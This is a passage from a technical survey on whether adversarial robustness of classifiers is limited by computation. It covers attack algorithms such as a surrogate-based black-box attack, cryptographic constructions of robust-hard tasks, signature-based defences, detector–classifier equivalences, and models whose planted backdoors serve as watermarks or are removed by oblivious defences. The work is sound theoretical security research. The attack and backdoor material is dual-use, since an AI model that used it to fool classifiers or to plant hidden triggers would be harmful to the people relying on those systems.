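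However, for an original label y, the same algorithm can instead aim for the inputs that h does not label y. If there are two equally common labels and h gives each of them to at least 10% of inputs, the attacker can find such an input quickly without querying c. If h gives one of the labels to fewer than 10% of inputs, it is already wrong on at least 40% of unaltered inputs. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody make a similar remark about attacks that only have to change the classifier's own prediction.

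A reject symbol does not prevent such attacks if the classifier gives wrong labels to a noticeable fraction of untouched inputs. The attacker can aim for the wrongly labelled inputs and avoid the rejected ones.

When coordinates are independent, an attack can succeed even against a perfect classifier, because the attacker can turn the input into a real example of the other class. With a million independent coordinates and two balanced labels, the 2019 bound on the average number of changes this takes is 1,177. Small changes often alter the true label in such a problem, so the classifier's new output can't be called a mistake on the usual grounds that the true label has stayed the same.

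### What this implies for images

If the pixels of a 784-pixel image were independent and the ten digits were equally common, changing about 60 pixels on average would turn a typical picture into a genuine 3. But a picture with independent pixels looks like random noise, and the theorems do not apply to real images.

There is also a more general reason to doubt that these attacks extend to images. If two common classes are so far apart that no attacker can turn one into the other within the budget, the distribution is not concentrated at that distance. No algorithm can then move most inputs into every large set, because that would require moving them from one class to the other. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. The results are therefore strong evidence against a general defence based on hardness, but weak evidence about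 images.

The version for dependent coordinates suggests a different attack on image classifiers. A generative model that produces pictures pixel by pixel could supply the random completions. An attacker could override some of the model's choices to steer it towards a picture that the classifier gets wrong. But the later pixels would adapt to each override, so the result might look nothing like the picture the attacker started from.

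### A guaranteed attack on image classifiers

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, prove a guarantee for a black-box attack that does not require independent pixels. The attacker wants an adversarial example within L-infinity distance r of an image x, and can query the target classifier. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a smaller network, the surrogate, to copy the target's labels on a set of stored images that includes x.
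2. Use the surrogate's gradients to find an image z near x that the surrogate mislabels.
3. Query the target on z, and stop if it gives the same wrong label.
4. Otherwise, add z and the target's label to the stored images, and shrink the search region around z.

The distance between consecutive candidates must shrink each round to at most t times its previous value, where t < 1, so after j rounds it is at most t^(j−1)·r. The proof assumes that the surrogate copies every stored label with a margin of at least ε, and that its scores change by at most γ per unit of L-infinity distance. Once the distance falls below ε/γ, the surrogate must give the new candidate the label that the target gave the previous one. Because the surrogate mislabels the new candidate, the target must have mislabelled the previous one, which is therefore an adversarial example.

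In the experiments, t is 0.99 and r is 0.125. If ε/γ were 0.001, the guarantee would apply after about 480 rounds.

The proof also assumes that step 2 succeeds in every round, which cannot remain true if the target is robust at x. Every stored candidate then has the correct label. Once the candidates are close enough together, the surrogate must label the next one correctly too, so step 2 fails. The lemma therefore does not show that any particular classifier is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov describe the assumption as verifiable in practice, but an attacker can verify it only by running the attack.

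They tested the method on ResNet-50 and ViT-B, two widely used image classifiers, with 100 correctly classified images in each setting. The method found an adversarial example for every image, using fewer than 500 queries on average. The changes were fairly large. On ImageNet, the average L-infinity distance was between 0.122 and 0.165, or about 31 to 42 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, it was about 13 to 18 steps, whereas attacks on that dataset are often limited to 8. In three of the four ImageNet settings, the average distance was above the radius of 0.125, so some of the adversarial examples lay outside the region the lemma covers.

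The lemma limits the number of rounds but not the time needed to train each surrogate, so it does not prove that a polynomial-time attack exists. An image classifier could satisfy the definition of computational robustness without contradicting the lemma.

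## Hardness that obstructs the learner, and the assumptions a defence needs

Computational hardness can obstruct the defender as well as the attacker. A robust classifier may exist and run quickly, and yet no efficient learning algorithm may be able to find it. In May 2018 Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons why every known learning algorithm produces classifiers with adversarial examples:

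- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- Finding one from a realistic amount of data takes too much computation.
- Researchers have not found the right algorithm yet.

Later that year Bubeck and colleagues added a fifth, in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient program computes it. For images, human vision suggests that a fast robust classifier exists. Such a classifier may still be impossible to learn efficiently, as is provably the case for some artificial tasks.

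### A label bit and a hidden function

The simplest of these tasks is the problem from Degwekar and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which the first bit of each input reveals the label. The rest of the input depends on a pseudorandom function F_k, which maps a string to a single bit. Anyone with the secret key k can compute F_k quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from fair coin flips. Such functions exist if one-way functions do.

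To produce an example with label y, the sampler takes four steps:

1. Draw a random string x.
2. Compute c = F_k(x), and flip c if y = 1.
3. Encode the pair (x, c) in m bits with an error-correcting code.
4. Output the bit y, followed by the encoding.

For example, suppose x = 1011 and F_k(x) = 1. Then the input for label 0 is a 0 followed by Encode(1011, 1), and the input for label 1 is a 1 followed by Encode(1011, 0).

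A classifier that reads only the first bit is accurate, but flipping that bit changes its answer. Someone with the key k can instead ignore the first bit, decode (x, c) from the rest and compare c with F_k(x). This classifier is also fast, and it withstands up to m/8 bit changes, where m is the length of the encoding in bits. For a 10,000-bit encoding, that is 1,250 changes.

The learner does not have the key. It can decode each training example and work out F_k(x) for that x, but a new input almost always contains a string it has not seen, and F_k of that string looks random to the learner. If an attacker overwrites the first bit of every input with 0, the classifier must predict F_k(x) to find the label, so every efficiently learned classifier is right with probability at most 1/2 + negl(n). The attacker does not need to query the classifier or know anything about it.

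When this kind of construction uses a pseudorandom function, an efficient robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn. Döttling and colleagues instead summarise this kind of construction as a task with no efficient robust classifier.

A learner can get enough data to identify a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if a finite set of candidates contains one, the number of examples needed to find it grows only logarithmically with the size of the set. A 128-bit key gives 2¹²⁸ candidates. If a candidate's robust error is above 1% on one of the labels, it passes a test on 9,000 examples of that label with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁹⁰. The chance that any such candidate passes is therefore below 20%. But running the test on every key takes 2¹²⁸ trials.

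### Hidden subspaces and a generator with a trapdoor

The hardness result for Bubeck and colleagues' first task needs no cryptographic assumption but applies only to statistical-query algorithms. The inputs are d-dimensional vectors that look like standard Gaussian noise in most directions. Inside a hidden random subspace, the two labels occupy well-separated regions, but each label's distribution matches many moments of a Gaussian, so the averages that statistical-query algorithms receive contain very little information about where the subspace is.

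For any constants M and ε, Bubeck and colleagues construct a classification task on d-dimensional inputs of length of order √d, for which some classifier tolerates L2 changes of length M. A statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that tolerates even changes of length ε, although a simple linear rule is accurate on unaltered inputs. The statistical-query model covers gradient descent and logistic regression, but not nearest-neighbour methods. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for all efficient algorithms, but they have not proved it.

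Their second task replaces this restriction with quadratic residuosity, a standard assumption from number theory. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N = pq from certain other numbers without the factors of N. A classifier must distinguish random strings from the outputs of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, and an added coordinate reveals the label.

In Degwekar and colleagues' version, the generator starts with a square modulo N and squares it repeatedly. It outputs one bit of each result, such as whether it is odd, except for the last result, which it outputs in full. With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 4, the results are 16, 25 and 9, so the output is 0, 1 and 9. Someone who knows the factors of N can take square roots to get from 9 back to 25 and 16, and check the two bits. To anyone else, the output of a full-sized generator looks random.

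Bubeck and colleagues state that the task has an efficient classifier that tolerates Euclidean changes proportional to √n. Changing t bits moves a string by √t, so such a classifier would tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the bits. One exists if computation is unlimited, because outputs are rare. A generator that stretches 500 bits to 1,000 has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and at most 2⁴⁶⁹ strings lie within 100 bits of each. Fewer than one random string in two billion is therefore that close to any output. A classifier that checks whether a string lies within 50 bits of an output is almost always still correct after 50 bits are changed.

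The efficient version of the claim is unproven. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the factors help only to recognise an exact output. In the example, changing the last bit of 9 (1001 in binary) gives 8, which is not a square modulo 77, so the check fails. Someone with the factors can try undoing each possible combination of changes, but a 10,000-bit string has about 1.7 × 10¹¹ combinations of three changes and about 3 × 10³³ of ten. This search therefore gives an efficient classifier only for a constant number of changes. Adding an error-correcting code to the construction solves the problem.

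### Larger budgets and weaker assumptions

Degwekar and colleagues also construct tasks for which no efficient robust classifier exists. They replace F_k with a function g that no small program can predict better than a coin flip. Most functions have this property, so the result needs no unproven assumption. With unlimited computation, a classifier can still evaluate g and withstand m/8 changes.

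However, nobody can generate examples of this task efficiently, because the sampler also has to compute g. A one-way permutation f, a one-way function that only rearranges the strings of each length, avoids this problem. The sampler draws a random string r, puts f(r) in place of x, and uses a bit that depends on r and is hard to compute from f(r). The sampler can compute this bit because it started from r, but a classifier receives only f(r).

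Another task, which Degwekar and colleagues consider more natural, has no separate label bit. Inputs with label 0 are codewords of a random linear code, and inputs with label 1 are codewords with every bit flipped. Simple linear algebra is enough to separate the labels and even to generate new examples, but it fails if an attacker flips a few randomly chosen bits. Under the learning parity with noise assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these slightly corrupted codewords from random strings. The sampler can create the code together with a secret trapdoor, which allows efficient classification even after on the order of √m bits have been changed.

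In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) assume only that some learning problem is hard in the PAC framework. They repeat each bit of its inputs 2k + 1 times and append the label. An attacker who can change k bits cannot alter the majority in any group of copies but can flip the label bit. A robust learner would also solve the original problem, since one can repeat the bits of any new string and append a random last bit. The construction is simple, but the attacker can change only a small fraction of the bits, about 0.5% if the original strings have 100 bits.

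| Source and task | Assumption | Changes a robust classifier tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues: generator outputs | quadratic residuosity | a constant fraction of the bits with unlimited computation; a constant number if efficient |
| Degwekar and colleagues: pseudorandom function | one-way functions | m/8, efficiently with the key |
| Degwekar and colleagues: unpredictable function | none | m/8, with unlimited computation only |
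| Degwekar and colleagues: shifted codewords | learning parity with noise | about 0.1m with unlimited computation; order √m with the trapdoor |
| Gourdeau and colleagues: repeated bits | a hard PAC learning problem | k out of (2k + 1)n + 1 |

### Is this why image classifiers fail?

When Bubeck and colleagues published their two tasks together in 2019, they suggested that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable byproduct of the computational limits of learning algorithms. Degwekar and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from what they call a win-win result, in which either an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier or the task yields new cryptography.

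The theorem assumes that some classifier labels at least 90% of inputs robustly. It also assumes that a single efficient attacker, P, alters inputs so that every efficiently learned classifier is right on at most 60% of them. Applying P to the examples of each label produces two distributions. The robust classifier tells them apart, but no efficient algorithm does so reliably. A standard theorem shows how to construct a one-way function from such a pair.

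The pair also resembles public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, one draws an example whose label is that bit and applies P, and the robust classifier decrypts the result. The scheme requires generating fresh examples, which only someone with the key can do in the pseudorandom-function task. It also requires creating the task and its robust classifier together, but natural tasks come without a known robust classifier.

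Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying images gave rise to one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption. They therefore suggest that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it, though researchers may not have discovered that algorithm yet.

The argument is weaker than it first appears, partly because P must work against every learner without being adapted to any of them, as Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge. Attacks on neural networks usually exploit the particular network, and training on the output of one fixed attack often teaches a network to resist that attack. They do not know how to obtain a one-way function if P may query the classifier, so image classification could be hard to learn robustly without producing any cryptography.

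The proof also requires that someone can generate the examples efficiently, a condition missing from the formal statement. Without this condition, the task based on an unpredictable function would prove that one-way functions exist, which nobody has done. For images, a generative model could meet it.

### Changes of a single bit

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that robust learning can also fail because the data lack the necessary information, even if the attacker changes only one bit. Suppose the true label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and these bits are equal in every natural input. The learner cannot tell which rule is right from any amount of data. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and every classifier is wrong under one of them. If both rules are equally likely to be right, the average adversarial risk is at least 1/2.

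Their general theorem covers every class of labelling rules except trivial ones, which contain either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input. For any other class, if the natural inputs may follow any distribution, no learner with a polynomial number of examples is robust against one-bit changes, however much computation it uses.

The result is less severe for well-behaved distributions. In the earlier problem, where the inputs are random n-bit strings and a hidden set of bits must all be 1, an efficient learner can withstand a number of changes proportional to log n. No learner with polynomially many examples can withstand a number that grows faster than log n. For example, if the hidden set has 40 bits, only one string in 2⁴⁰ has label 1, so the training data almost certainly contain none and give no information about the set. Yet an attacker who knows the set can give about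 half of all strings the label 1 by changing at most 20 bits.

These results don't contradict the theorem that a logarithmic number of examples is enough, because they use the error-region criterion. Under this criterion, a classifier must match the true label of the altered input, and the training data may contain no inputs like it. Bubeck and colleagues compare the output with the original label and assume that a robust classifier exists. In the two-bit example, no classifier can meet their condition, because both 00 and 11 are one change away from 01. The single-bit theorem is therefore not evidence that computational hardness is the obstacle to robust learning.

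### Hard for the learner and hard for the attacker

In a robust-hard problem, the learner cannot find a robust classifier, and attacking the classifiers it does find can be as easy as overwriting a bit, so hardness helps the attacker. In the signature defence, the classifier is easy to build and the attacker faces the hard problem. Garg and colleagues show in Corollary 9 that one task can have both kinds of hardness, by adding signatures to a robust-hard problem.

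A proof that robust learning is hard does not rule out a computational defence. It can strengthen the case for one, because efficient learners cannot get the stronger guarantee of robustness against unbounded attackers.

### What a gap between attackers implies

The signature defence assumes that one-way functions exist. Garg and colleagues prove in their Theorem 18 that some hardness is necessary, so a defender cannot avoid assumptions altogether. The theorem concerns an efficient learner whose risk is at most α against bounded attackers and at least β against unbounded attackers with the same budget. It assumes that the gap β − α is at least ε, where 1/ε is at most polynomial in n, and that sampling examples and checking distances are both efficient.

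The theorem then gives an efficient way to generate Boolean formulas that are hard to satisfy. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT, and a satisfying assignment is a choice of values that makes it true. Each generated formula has a satisfying assignment, except with negligible probability, but every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding one. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this gives an NP problem that is hard on average, on instances that can be generated efficiently.

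**Writing an attack as a formula.** The sampler acts as the challenger in the robustness game. It draws training data, trains h and draws a test example (x, y). It then writes a formula stating that h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within the budget.

The toy message filter outputs "phishing" only on 111. If x = 111 and the budget is one change, the formula requires at least two of the bits a, b and c of x′ to be true, but not all three. Its satisfying assignments are 110, 101 and 011, which are exactly the adversarial examples. The Cook–Levin theorem allows the same translation for any efficient classifier, with only polynomial growth in size. If the classifier can reject inputs by outputting ★, the formula must also exclude the altered inputs it rejects. The printed proof omits this condition.

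Such a formula is satisfiable with probability at least β, and an efficient solver succeeds with probability at most α, up to a negligible error. With α = 2% and β = 95%, as in the earlier example of a vulnerable classifier, the formulas are hard to solve, but up to 5% of them may have no solution.

The proof combines k = n/ε² independent formulas of this kind into one that requires solutions to at least a fraction (α + β)/2 of them, here 48.5%. Since about 95% have solutions, the combined formula is unsatisfiable with probability at most e^(−n/4). Requiring solutions to every formula would not help, because 100 such formulas are all satisfiable only about 0.6% of the time.

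An efficient solver can solve only about 2% of the formulas on average, but it might occasionally solve a whole batch and otherwise solve none. The first step of the proof therefore shows only that every efficient solver fails on the combined formula with probability at least about ε/3.

Suppose some solver failed less often. To solve a single given formula, one could place it at a random position among k − 1 fresh ones and run this solver on the batch. The solver cannot tell which formula is the given one, so it would solve it with probability at least

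(1 − ε/3)·(α + β)/2 ≥ α + ε/6.

This contradicts the limit of α. In the example, the solver would succeed about 33% of the time instead of 2%.

**Amplifying the hardness.** The final sampler generates many combined formulas and requires a solution to all of them. If a solver failed independently on each with probability at least ε/3, its chance of solving 3n/ε of them would be at most e⁻ⁿ. Solvers need not treat the formulas independently, but a standard result on repeated puzzles still makes the chance negligible. (The lemma as printed starts from a success rate of at most ε. It should start from a rate of at most 1 − ε, which is how the standard result works.)

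The proof also requires α to bound the risk against white-box attackers, because each formula contains a full description of h. The theorem does not state this requirement, and the robustness game by default allows attackers only queries.

When attackers can only query the classifier, a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers can exist without any hard problem. Suppose each input ends in 128 random bits. The learner copies these bits from one training example and outputs a classifier that errs exactly when an input ends in the same bits. An attacker making a realistic number of queries almost never finds them, while an unbounded attacker can try all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. But the classifier's description contains the bits, so the corresponding formula is easy to solve.

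### Why hard formulas may not give one-way functions

A one-way function can be used to generate hard problems together with their solutions, because whoever picks x and computes f(x) already knows an input that f maps to that value. The sampler in Theorem 18 can generate problems without their solutions, since it trains a classifier and draws an input without looking for an adversarial example. Degwekar and colleagues describe the same difference between average-case hardness of NP and one-way functions.

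The sampler maps its random bits to a formula, but this function may not be one-way. Inverting it means recovering the random bits, which may be easy even when solving the formula is hard.

A one-way function follows if the sampler can also produce an adversarial example x′ from its random bits. Let the function map those bits to h, x and y. Anyone who inverts it can rerun the sampler and obtain an adversarial example, which is supposed to be infeasible. The sampler in Construction 13, for example, has the signing key and can make a valid signature for an input with label 0. For an ordinary image classifier, nobody creates the adversarial examples in advance, so this argument does not apply.

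Garg and colleagues leave open whether every gap gives one-way functions. The following construction, which is not in their paper, shows that a positive answer would settle a much more general question. Assume only that someone can sample hard satisfiable formulas:

- Each input consists of an error-corrected encoding of a random formula φ and a random label y, followed by a string z with one bit for each variable of φ. In genuine inputs, z is all zeros.
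- The classifier decodes φ and y. It outputs y, unless z satisfies φ, in which case it outputs the opposite label.

Genuine inputs almost always get the right label, because otherwise the all-zeros string would be an easy solution to many of the formulas. A bounded attacker who stays within the code's error limit cannot change φ or y, and so must find a satisfying assignment. An unbounded attacker finds one and writes it into z, which stays within the error limit if the encoding is long enough. The risk from a bounded attacker is then negligible and the risk from an unbounded one is close to 1, even though the sampler has no access to a solution.

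Together with Theorem 18, this means that a gap against white-box attackers is possible exactly when someone can sample hard satisfiable formulas. If every such gap gave one-way functions, the ability to sample these formulas would be enough to construct one-way functions. Whether it is enough is a long-standing open problem.

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, none of which anyone had proved impossible. They differ in which problems are hard, and so in which defences are possible.

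| World | Problems in NP | One-way functions | Gap between white-box attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | easy | no | impossible |
| Heuristica | hard in the worst case, easy on average | no | impossible |
| Pessiland | hard on average | no | possible with hard formulas, but not with signatures |
| Minicrypt | hard on average | yes, but no public-key encryption | possible with signatures |
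| Cryptomania | hard on average | yes, with public-key encryption | possible with signatures |

Signatures are available in Minicrypt despite their public verification keys, although the short ones in Construction 7 need exponentially hard one-way functions.

The defence in Pessiland would have little practical value, because a classifier that ignores z is robust even against unbounded attackers. A task like that of Corollary 9, where efficient learners cannot find such a classifier, would be more useful. The known tasks of this kind that anyone can sample efficiently rely on one-way functions or stronger assumptions. Theorem 18 does not show whether these assumptions are necessary.

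## Whether detecting tampering is enough

Construction 7 wins the robustness game by rejecting altered inputs, so it never has to label them correctly. Error-correcting codes suggest that detecting altered inputs and labelling them correctly may be close in difficulty, though labelling looks much harder. A code that can detect any d changes can also correct any d/2. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves the same relation for classifiers if computing time is ignored.

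### Turning a detector into a classifier

A detector f is a classifier that may output ★. It is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and gives every altered input within ε either the correct label or ★. The information-theoretic risk AdvRisk(f; ε) is the probability that f is not robust on a random input.

Tramèr builds from f a classifier g that never rejects. Given a possibly altered input x̂, g works as follows:

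1. Run f on x̂. If f gives a label, output it.
2. Otherwise, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that f accepts, and output f's label for x′.
3. If no such input exists, output a random label.

By the theorem, AdvRisk(g; ε/2) ≤ AdvRisk(f; ε), and g's ordinary risk is no higher than f's. For the proof, suppose f is robust on x and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If f accepts x̂, f labels it correctly. If f rejects x̂, the search cannot fail, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. Any x′ that the search returns lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so f labels it correctly.

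For example, suppose the only natural inputs are 00000, with label 0, and 11111, with label 1. A detector that accepts only these two strings catches any change of up to four bits. If an attacker turns 00000 into 01001, a search for the nearest natural input still finds 00000, two changes away. After a third change, to 01011, the search finds 11111 and outputs the wrong label.

One consequence is that impossibility results for classifiers extend to detectors. If no classifier is robust at distance ε, no detector is robust at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the five-bit example rules that out. No classifier withstands three changes, yet the detector withstands four.)

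Tramèr also proves a converse. A classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. It may also reject unaltered inputs, so its ordinary risk can rise to the classifier's adversarial risk. The paper states the converse for every metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between the original input x and the altered input x̂. That point always exists under L2 and L-infinity distance, but may not exist under Hamming distance when ε is odd. For example, suppose the input is a single bit that equals its label. The classifier that outputs this bit is robust at distance 1/2, because no other input is that close, but no detector is robust at distance 1.

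The search in step 2 makes g impractical for all but very small budgets, but g needs no more training data than f.

### Checking published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Miller and colleagues, for example, reported results in 2019 that amount to at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, these results imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

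Many papers report a detector's error rates separately, and Tramèr adds them up. Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 that mislabels 5% of unaltered images, rejects up to 20% of them and misses up to 19% of attacks at distance 4. Its robust accuracy is therefore at least 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier at distance 2. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed the attacker a distance of 8.9. This is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can substitute a different digit.

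Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

A claim that implies a breakthrough is suspicious only if the breakthrough would be hard even with unlimited computing time. Tramèr gives some evidence that it would be. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. This suggests that classifiers are limited more by data than by computation. The evidence covers only images and existing methods, and Tramèr notes that computation does matter for some artificial tasks.

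Extra computation clearly helps certified defences, since a program could in principle check every input within the radius. Even so, the published figures closely fit the factor of two. The best certified classifier in the comparison reached 39% at an L-infinity distance of 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### Detectors that only bounded attackers cannot fool

Tramèr's theorem applies to Construction 7 but gives no useful bound, because AdvRisk(f; ε) counts every adversarial example within ε, including those that nobody can feasibly find. In the earlier example, an unbounded attacker needs at most 532 changes to fool the signed classifier on most images, so AdvRisk(f; 1,000) is large. The theorem guarantees only that g's risk at 500 changes is no higher than AdvRisk(f; 1,000).

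The failure is in the search. Suppose g receives an image with 20 changed pixels and its old signature. The detector accepts the genuine input, which is 20 changes away. But altered images with valid signatures also exist within 500 changes, since two unrelated 512-bit strings differ in only about 256 places. An unlimited search can find one of these forgeries, and g then gives the forgery's label.

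A search with limited computation would not find forgeries. The following bound is not in either paper but follows from the same proof. Let g use a polynomial-time search, and let s′ be the attacker's size s plus the cost of the search. Then

AdvRisk(g; ε/2, s) ≤ AdvRisk(f; ε, s′) + Pr[the search fails].

The attacker and the search together form one bounded attacker with budget ε, so they rarely reach an accepted input with a wrong label. The remaining risk is that the search finds nothing. If an attacker has changed three of the 1,296 bits in the image and signature, g needs to test about 362 million combinations. Ten changed bits give more than 10²⁴ combinations.

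For some tasks, no efficient method can recover the label after tampering. One example adds signatures, as in Construction 7, to the problem from Degwekar and colleagues in which the first bit reveals the label and a pseudorandom function hides it in the rest. An attacker overwrites the first bit and the whole signature with zeros. The verification key is unrelated to the label, so, as in the original problem, every efficiently learned classifier that cannot abstain is right with probability at most 1/2 + negl(n).

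With a 512-bit signature, this attack takes about 257 changes, while the signature check rejects altered inputs even when the attacker can make up to 1,000. As n grows, the attack needs only polylogarithmically many changes, while the detector withstands a number proportional to n. So against computationally bounded attackers, a good detector does not guarantee that an efficient robust classifier exists at half the distance, or at any fixed fraction of it.

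Signatures can nevertheless help a system recover a message that has been tampered with. In 2005 Silvio Micali, Chris Peikert, Madhu Sudan and David Wilson combined them with list decoding, which produces a short list of possible messages when there are too many errors to identify just one. The sender signs the message before encoding it, and the receiver picks the candidate with a valid signature. For strings of bits, this raises the share of corrupted bits that the receiver can correct from just under a quarter to just under half, provided the attacker has limited computing power and the receiver already has the right verification key.

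### Flagging a batch or answering it again

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences, detection and mitigation, in which every party runs in polynomial time. As in the later definition by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, the defender publishes a model f and may keep some private information, and the attacker replies with a batch of inputs, which need not stay within any perturbation budget. In both defences, the defender then outputs a bit b, where b = 1 flags the whole batch as suspicious. In mitigation, the defender also computes new answers to the batch.

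Both definitions require f to have a low error rate on natural inputs and the defender to rarely flag natural batches. Defence by detection succeeds if, with high probability, either f errs on at most a fraction ε of the attacker's batch or the defender flags the batch (b = 1). Defence by mitigation applies the same test to the defender's new answers instead of f's.

For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning the classifier f's answers. A detector built from a mitigator runs the mitigator on the batch and flags it if the mitigator does, or if too many of the mitigator's answers differ from f's.

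Suppose a batch has 1,000 inputs, and f and the mitigator each make at most 10 errors on a natural batch. Then they can disagree on at most 20 inputs. If an attack makes f wrong on 100 inputs while the mitigator is wrong on at most 10, they disagree on at least 90. A threshold of 50 separates these cases, although an attack that causes only 40 errors may go undetected.

This conversion is efficient in both time and data, unlike Tramèr's, and it needs no cryptographic assumption. But it produces a mitigator, which may flag a batch instead of answering correctly. The lemma therefore does not contradict the example above, in which a detector works but every efficient classifier that must answer fails.

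### Tasks with many correct answers

The conversion from mitigation to detection works only when each input has one correct answer. Two good replies to a request for a poem will almost always differ, so a disagreement between f and the mitigator is not evidence of an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task, where each input has many valid outputs, for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

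In this task, each input has a level, and a valid answer to an input of level k is another input of level at least k + √k, rounded down. A level-k input contains a proof that its maker knows k different signatures on one fixed message. These signatures come mainly from samples of the data, so producing a higher-level input takes more samples.

An attacker starts from a low level and repeatedly feeds f's answers back into it. If f was trained on 10,000 samples, about 200 valid answers in a row would take the level past 10,000, which is more than the training data can support. So f must fail at some point. The attacker encrypts the input on which f fails and submits it. Half of natural inputs are also encrypted, so the detector cannot identify this input's unusually high level.

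The construction uses three cryptographic tools:

- **Strongly unforgeable signatures** stop anyone from making a new signature even on a message that already has one.
- **Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs** are short proofs that anyone can check. They show that someone knows k signatures without revealing them, so an attacker cannot collect signatures from the answers.
- **Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption** hides the levels but lets the model compute on encrypted inputs. The identity-based version also gives the attacker decryption keys for some inputs, which it needs to check where f fails.

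If these tools exist, a mitigator can protect a model trained on K samples by using on the order of √K fresh samples. Detection fails even if the detector can draw any polynomial number of samples and the attacker can draw only a constant number.

In a later version of the construction, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss illustrate mitigation with proportions. With K = 40,000, the defender keeps 10,000 signatures from training, and the attacker draws at most 10,000 samples and cannot get above level 10,000. A valid answer at that level needs 10,100 signatures, so the defender collects another 100 from fresh data and proves that it knows them all. If the input is encrypted, the defender does this under the encryption.

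Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the defender could also collect the extra samples during training and store them privately. The defender's advantage comes from data that the attacker cannot extract from the published model. The task proves that detection and mitigation can differ, but it is little evidence about language models because it is highly artificial.

A defender can sometimes correct errors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to remove planted backdoors when the true function F is linear or a low-degree polynomial. If F is linear, then F(x) = F(x + r) − F(r) for every r, so the defender can query the model at x + r and r instead of x. In modular arithmetic, choosing r at random makes each of these inputs look random, whatever x the attacker chose. A model that errs on 1% of random inputs therefore gives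 the correct result for any x with probability at least 98%. Image labels have no known structure of this kind.

### Defences, watermarks and transferable attacks

Some classification tasks allow neither detection nor correction. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

- **An adversarial defence.** As in defence by detection, the defender publishes a model and flags any batch on which it makes too many errors.
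- **A watermark.** The owner plants a backdoor in a model and keeps a set of queries that trigger it. Anyone who uses the model gets these queries wrong and cannot tell them from natural inputs. Someone who trains a model from scratch answers them correctly, so the errors identify a copied model.
- **A transferable attack.** The attacker produces inputs that look natural but fool every defender within a stated computing limit, including those who train their own models.

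The simplest known transferable attack, by Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss, needs only public-key encryption. A natural input consists of a public key, the label y and an encryption of y. The attacker replaces the visible label with a random bit. A defender without the secret key cannot tell whether this bit matches the encrypted label, and so can neither notice the attack nor label the inputs more accurately than by guessing. Głuch and colleagues originally used fully homomorphic encryption, which is believed to be a stronger assumption. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack can be used to build a cryptographic primitive.

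Transferable attacks are impossible for tasks of bounded VC dimension. For these tasks, Głuch and colleagues construct a defence that works even against unbounded attackers. The VC dimension of a set of labelling rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that output 1 above some threshold on a line have VC dimension 1, because none can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Some tasks of bounded VC dimension also have a watermark that is secure against sufficiently fast adversaries.

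The result depends on how much computation the attacker and defender can each do. Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that, whenever a defence exists, T² steps are enough to defend against an attacker limited to T steps. Against an attacker who takes 10¹² steps, the defender may therefore need up to 10²⁴. With signatures, by contrast, the attacker needs far more computation than the defender, because forging a signature is much harder than signing or checking one.

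The square comes from game theory. In the later proof by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, attackers and defenders of size about T play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from about T circuits, and combining these circuits into one gives a circuit of size about T². If the attackers have the advantage, their combined circuit is a transferable attack. Otherwise, the defenders' combined circuit gives a defence. With this quadratic gap, the watermark is no longer needed as a third option, although the remaining guarantee may hold for only half of all input lengths. This version also uses the weaker detection test described earlier, which compares flag rates.

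| Model | Who is limited | The defender loses if | Rejection | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, Construction 7 | attacker: polynomial time and a perturbation budget | an altered input gets a wrong label | each input | one-way functions, exponentially hard for short signatures |
| Tramèr, detector | attacker: perturbation budget only | any input within the budget gets a wrong label | each input | none |
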